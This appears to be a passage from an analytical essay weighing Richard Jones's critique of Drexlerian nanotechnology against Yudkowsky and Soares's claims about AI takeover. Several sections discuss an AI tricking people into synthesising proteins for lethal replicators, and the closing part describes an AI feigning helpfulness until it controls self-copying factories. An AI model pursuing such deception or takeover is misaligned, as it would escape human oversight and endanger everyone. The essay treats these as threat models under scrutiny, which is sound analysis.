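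These are real advances on the part of the route that Jones never disputed. They suit his programme at least as well as Drexler's, because the new proteins are soft and work in water. Drexler says that the chain of developments "remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work goes. He doesn't say what the intermediate materials are, so Jones's question about how to move beyond devices that work in water has no answer yet.

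Drexler also writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He tells readers they can ignore his own subject for most practical purposes, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research point the same way.

Drexler has supported MSEP.one, a free program for designing and simulating molecular machines. *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a post by someone who attended the launch, says the program is meant to prompt better designs for atomically precise manufacturing. Such designs could fill in some of the black boxes Jones complains about, even while nobody can build what they describe.

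### Too little money or too hard a problem

Proponents attribute the slow progress to neglect. Drexler says that other scientists "hijacked" the word nanotechnology to fund research on new materials, and that his original idea decayed into science fiction. Freitas and Merkle illustrate the neglect with figures from the Nanofactory Collaboration, which values the time and equipment its members donated at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. The increase came mostly from Moriarty's grant.

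Jones, who sat on funding panels in Britain and the United States, saw no conspiracy to keep money from molecular nanotechnology. A few million dollars is a small sum in either country's science budget. In the comments on *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he said the field wasn't getting the money because very few scientists applied, and they didn't apply because very few thought it had "the remotest chance of working".

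The two sides disagreed less about the next step. Jones would have given $2 million for two years of preliminary studies, or $1 million a year. The Nanofactory Collaboration said its ideal budget for the next five years was between $1 million and $5 million a year. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee also recommended experiments, having found no experimental results that would let anyone reliably predict whether such manufacturing was feasible.

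So proponents needed money to get the results that would attract funding. The Ottawa laboratory got around this problem because the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government paid for it. The 2026 paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors, far more people than Freitas and Merkle could have hired on their earlier budgets.

That laboratory's results support the complaint about funding. Money seems to have been necessary, since a properly equipped team did what theorists with spare time could not. But the work has still been slow, which supports Jones's view that the problem is hard. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Allis says that patent applications took the place of journal articles for years before the first experimental paper on the molecular tools appeared in August 2025. The longest carbon chain in the 2026 papers has four atoms.

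### Jones against transcendence

Jones also criticizes, more broadly, how people come to believe that such technologies are near. His 2008 blog essay *The Economy of Promises* starts with his own profession. The US National Cancer Institute had opened its nanotechnology plan with the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The plan never claims that nanotechnology will do this, but readers could easily think it does. Jones describes how a cautious paper becomes a press release saying that the research "could" lead to a revolution, and how news reports then drop the caution. Scientists also have an incentive to exaggerate when they apply for grants.

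Jones extends the argument to ethics, drawing on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. He argues that once somebody shows that an outcome is conceivable and breaks no natural law, others say it would be irresponsible not to study its consequences, and the studies make the outcome look more likely than it is. Ideas can gain unearned credibility this way, but even a small chance of catastrophe may deserve attention, provided that people keep asking how small the chance is.

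In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor best known for predicting the singularity, says that nanobots will provide completely convincing virtual reality by 2030. As evidence that electronic devices can already exchange signals with neurons without touching them, he cites work on "neuron transistors" by Peter Fromherz at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. Jones looked up the paper and found that signals do go both ways, but only when the neurons sit directly on the transistor, where Fromherz's group had to grow them in flat layers. Kurzweil also cites a paper on quantum dots, tiny crystals of semiconductor, as showing communication between neurons and electronics. That paper reports a way of attaching the dots to neurons, and only suggests that devices might one day use them to control the cells.

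This weakens Kurzweil's timetable, because he used the papers as evidence that the technology was nearly ready. *Nanosystems*, which Jones himself considers a careful book, is unaffected.

In a January 2016 blog post, *Transhumanism*, Jones announced a 54-page e-book, *Against Transhumanism: The Delusion of Technological Transcendence*. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. The book collects his essays on nanotechnology, copying minds into computers and where these hopes came from. He traces them to the scientific left in early twentieth-century Britain and to the early Russian ideologues of space travel. He also accuses transhumanists of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to go along with it.

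Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer who likes Jones and recommends his work, called this accusation a "tired old strawman". Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, agrees with another commenter that determinists are a vocal group among transhumanists but far from the only one. He seems to be right. The charge fits people who predict dates by extrapolating a rising curve, as Kurzweil does, but not those who think that a technology is possible and that people will have to choose to build it.

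The history doesn't show whether the machines would work, either. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, one of those early Russian enthusiasts, was inspired by a philosopher who wanted science to raise the dead, but he also worked out the equation that engineers still use to calculate how much fuel a rocket needs. Jones comes closer to a relevant point when he warns that the desire not to die can overwhelm people's scepticism. That is a good reason to check their evidence more carefully, as Jones did with Kurzweil's footnotes, but it can't replace the checking. The desire not to die also explains hope for the machines better than fear of them, and Yudkowsky expects them to kill everyone.

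In the comments under the announcement, Prisco suggested that Jones might count as a transhumanist in one sense, since he was open to the possibility that even the most visionary hopes would eventually come true. Prisco added that Jones did not believe the technologies were imminent, "but then, I don't believe that either". Jones declined the label, saying he was "much too much of a miserable git".

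## Whether a superintelligence could build them quickly

In a 2022 essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might do it with nanotechnology. It would design proteins and get unsuspecting people to make them. The proteins would form a crude first factory, which would build tougher machines out of diamondoid. These would copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at once. He offered this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, and chose nanotechnology because Drexler and others had already analysed what physics seems to allow.

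He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on it much less in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They leave the detailed case to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, where they say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". The book's takeover story doesn't assume that the AI has a general ability for atomically precise manufacturing. But according to a review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the fictional AI does eventually invent microscopic self-replicating factories, only after it has weakened humanity with a pandemic and improved itself into a true superintelligence.

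The 2022 version depends on five premises, and Jones's objections reach some of them much better than others:

- Rigid nanomachines can exist and work. Five of Jones's six challenges are about this, though he doesn't call the machines impossible.
- They would outdo living things in ways that matter for a takeover. Jones doubts this too.
- A route leads to them from today's tools. Jones's sixth challenge applies directly, because Yudkowsky's scenario goes from proteins to diamondoid, the step that Jones can't see how to make.
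- A superintelligence could design them with few experiments. Jones has said little about this.
- People could not stop it in time. Jones's physics has no bearing on this, except that a slower project would leave more time to notice it.

Other people have done most of the work of applying Jones's arguments to AI takeover. His own remark in *Soft Machines* that AI might not help concerns developing the technology, not using it against anyone. He grants that the hope of AI speeding up the field might be plausible if politics alone had held it back. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, he sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology. He also cautions against calling anything impossible unless a scientific law forbids it.

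### Jones on nanotechnology as a catastrophic risk

In September 2014 Nick Beckstead interviewed Jones for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was then looking into nanotechnology as a possible cause of global catastrophe. The notes, GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), do not mention AI. Jones thought people might be able to make dangerous weapons with molecular manufacturing, but he wasn't particularly worried, because other ways of making weapons frightened him more. He expected robot weapons to become a threat sooner. He said they could get much cheaper within ten years and might reach groups other than governments. That forecast has held up well, since cheap armed drones are now common in war.

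He also doubted that anyone could mass-produce weapons quickly and cheaply with nanofactories. The price of a transistor covers the cost of developing it as well as the materials, and he expected the same of anything a nanofactory made. This argument is reasonable for a company that has to recover its investment, but much weaker for an AI that wants the weapons for itself. Once the AI had a working design and a factory that could copy itself, each further weapon would require only materials, energy and time.

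Jones's better reason for calm was that many steps lie between present technology and a self-copying nanofactory, and nobody knows what most of them are. He thought it "completely unclear" how to get from soft machines to hard ones, but he could not rule out such a transition on specific technical grounds.

He was more open to self-copying soft machines. He said that with £100 million he would hire theorists and chemists to work on molecular machines and their fuel, and would consider how to make something like artificial bacteria. He said these would resemble grey goo in some ways.

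### Whether the machines would outdo biology

Jones told Beckstead that molecular manufacturing was unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that organisms should be fairly easy to beat, partly because evolution is such an inefficient search process. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of s in a population of N takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread to everyone. With an advantage of 3 percent, which is large, it would take about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The mutation also has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading rather than dying out by luck.

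Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can rarely act on the combination. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs from the brain down the neck, around the aorta and back up to the throat, a detour of several metres. The layout made sense in fish, and evolution has been unable to redesign it from scratch.

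Strong bonds link the atoms along a protein's chain, but the folded chain keeps its shape mostly through weak forces, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to static cling. These forces are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and perhaps hundreds of times weaker. The two writers think life evolved to use such flimsy material because it is easy to modify. A small change to a protein often produces another working protein, which is much less likely with a tightly bonded structure, where most small changes produce nothing useful.

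As an example of what engineers could do instead, they cite Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micron across. Filled to 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They accept that the exact design might well fail, but say only one of many possible designs has to work.

The pseudonymous blogger bhauth, who writes about chemistry and materials, answered an earlier version of this argument in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Strong bonds do not guarantee a strong material, because most things break when a crack forms and spreads. Artificial diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, and carbon fibre is stronger than that. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness, so evolution has found strong materials where they were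 useful. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that evolution invented the freely rotating wheel only about three times. Bhauth replied that cells have many kinds of rotary motor, including ones that unwind DNA, and would have more if rotation were useful more often.

The evidence about films matters less for nanomachines than for bridges or aircraft. A film several millimetres wide has many flaws where a crack can start, while a crystal a micron across might have none. One commenter argued that a material with the right fine structure can come close to the strength its bonds allow, as spider silk does.

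Bhauth's argument about enzymes is more damaging because it concerns how the machines would be built. It challenges Yudkowsky's statement that he saw little reason to think enzymes for making diamond were physically difficult. Each carbon atom in diamond bonds to four others, and the last of these is especially hard to attach. Many reactions that join carbon atoms pass through a temporary double bond, which an atom already locked to three neighbours cannot form. The alternatives use highly reactive intermediates, which bhauth says enzymes can't stabilise. Bone is easier to make because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. A commenter who had first imagined an enzyme adding carbon atoms one by one came to think this would be very hard, though perhaps not hopeless.

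This makes Jones's objection to the protein route more specific. It does not rule out making diamond, since the Ottawa group has attached carbon atoms to silicon using molecular tools and no enzymes. But those experiments needed a vacuum chamber and a microscope at 4 K. An AI that had to use this method would need a specialised laboratory for a long time, which would be harder to hide than an order for some proteins.

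Greater strength alone would not let the machines overrun the living world either. They would also have to get energy and materials, copy themselves and survive outdoors. Yudkowsky and Soares put the doubling time of Drexler's replicators at about an hour, and note that some organisms already reproduce faster. They claim that the replicators' advantage would be toughness, which would let the machines go through cells as a lawnmower goes through grass. But the machines would still have to work despite the noise, sticking and contamination that Jones described, and outdoors they would lack a factory's vacuum and refrigeration.

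### Thinking in place of experiments

If some design would work, how quickly could a superintelligence find it? Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines could run at least 10,000 times faster than human minds, which would turn a year of thought into less than an hour. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also part of the supplement, they concede that such minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that thinking can often replace testing. They say a better reasoner gets more out of old data, finds quicker tests, and runs many rough ones in parallel. It can also build a device that works whichever of its guesses turns out to be right. The makers of the first GPS satellites did something similar when they included one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's relativity and one that did not.

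The time saved by faster thinking depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project would take people 60 years, and 10 percent of that time goes on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than people would do the other 54 years of work in about two days, but the project would still take six years. To finish in one year, the AI would also have to make the experiments six times faster or do without most of them.

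Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is protein folding. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a protein folds without a computer the size of a planet, and then AlphaFold did it on ordinary hardware. He is right that people overestimated the difficulty of that problem, but AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. No comparable data exist for rigid molecular machines, because hardly anyone has made even the simplest parts.

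The most detailed case for slow experiments comes from titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, looked into the research behind Yudkowsky's name for his machines and found that Yudkowsky had apparently made the name up in 2021. The real research was done by the Nanofactory Collaboration. One of its papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. With germanium atoms holding the pair, the tool failed to leave it behind in four out of five simulated attempts, and with silicon it failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium version worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The two simulations gave opposite answers about one small step, and it would take an experiment to settle which was right.

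Moriarty also told Titotal that his own group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the sample or applying a pulse of voltage. On diamond, the experimenter has to move the tip to a separate piece of metal to repair it, then move it back. Years of theoretical work on diamond had not predicted this problem. The group switched to silicon and did much better.

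From this, titotal guessed that Drexler's nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Titotal also called the field fairly dead, but the Ottawa results have since shown that to be wrong. But the proponents' forecasts have been worse. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

The 60-year guess assumes no intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that this avoided the real question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. In the exchange under the post, titotal put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible even in principle at 10 percent or less, and Kokotajlo put it at about 80 percent. Both thought it about 95 percent likely that some self-copying machine more impressive than present life is possible. Kokotajlo guessed there was a 50 percent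 chance, a figure he admitted he had more or less made up, that the superintelligences would produce a very powerful nanofactory of some kind, but only about a 5 percent chance that it would be diamondoid.

Titotal expected laboratory work to limit how fast an AI could proceed. An AI that employs people can work only as fast as they do, and an AI that wants to do without them would first need an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo replied that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation of human helpers could build one in a year or two. That may be so, but an AI that commands a nation has already gained a great deal of power by other means, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario starts with little more than an internet connection.

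Some automated laboratories already exist. MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025) describes the startup Lila Sciences as one of a new generation of companies using AI to plan and run experiments on materials. An AI would not have to invent the automated laboratory, but it would still need equipment suited to placing single atoms.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for Yudkowsky's view of what machine reasoning can do. In his and Soares's book, a fictional AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*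 (2026) that a computer had checked the proof. After results like these, it would be rash to say that a design problem is too hard for AI because people have failed at it for 30 years.

But mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, whereas experimental scientists have to run tests. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said that it had shrunk. These scientists were using present tools, so the survey cannot show what a superintelligence would do. A superintelligence might choose its experiments so well that it needed far fewer. Still, the answers fit titotal's expectation that testing would be the slow part.

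Nobody seems to have worked out how long the delay would last, so "a few years" and "many decades" are both guesses. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally extraordinary, within a year or two. The article argues in response that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for it to develop. It proposes choosing a technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would take. It cites Damon Binder's work on solar power as the only public example that came to mind.

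### Takeover without diamond

This may not matter much, because an AI could use something other than molecular nanotechnology. The LessWrong post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes two substitutes. One is engineered biology, including organisms designed to build larger machines. The other is a robotic factory that can make all its own parts and so copy itself without human help.

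Jones's arguments do little to rule out engineered biology or robot factories. Engineered biology is close to the soft nanotechnology he favours, and a commenter under the post who found *Soft Machines* persuasive drew the same conclusion. But biology offers an AI no obvious way to make computer chips. An AI that killed everyone with a disease would still need something to run the power stations and replace its hardware. Robot factories could do that, and they are large enough for ordinary engineering to apply.

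The main difference is speed. A population that doubles every hour grows a millionfold in 20 hours. The post cites Carl Feynman's estimate that a robot factory could copy itself in about five weeks, so the same growth would take nearly two years. Epoch AI reports that Binder's solar power system, built by abundant robot labour, could also double in a matter of weeks. Freitas once calculated that diamondoid replicators living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in under three days. Yudkowsky and Soares now think the limit could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

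Five weeks may be optimistic for the first factories. Another commenter guessed that a machine shop would take about five years to copy itself, even with electronics and other difficult parts supplied from outside. Such a system would depend on the human economy for a long time, and people could cut off its supplies. It would also need mines, power lines and buildings, which outsiders could see.

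If Jones is right and nothing quicker takes the place of Drexler's machines, an AI would probably need people for years. During that time, they could catch it misbehaving and try to correct it. Kraus suggests, for example, that cheaper AI models could monitor the messages and outputs of more powerful ones. If the nanofactory scenario is right, people might have no chance to respond after the first clear sign of trouble.

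The extra years would help only if people recognised the threat. An AI that needed factories would have good reason to be helpful until it had them, and the factories would look like profitable investments. The commenter who cited *Soft Machines* expects such an AI to explain the opportunity to investors and governments, who would then pay to build them.
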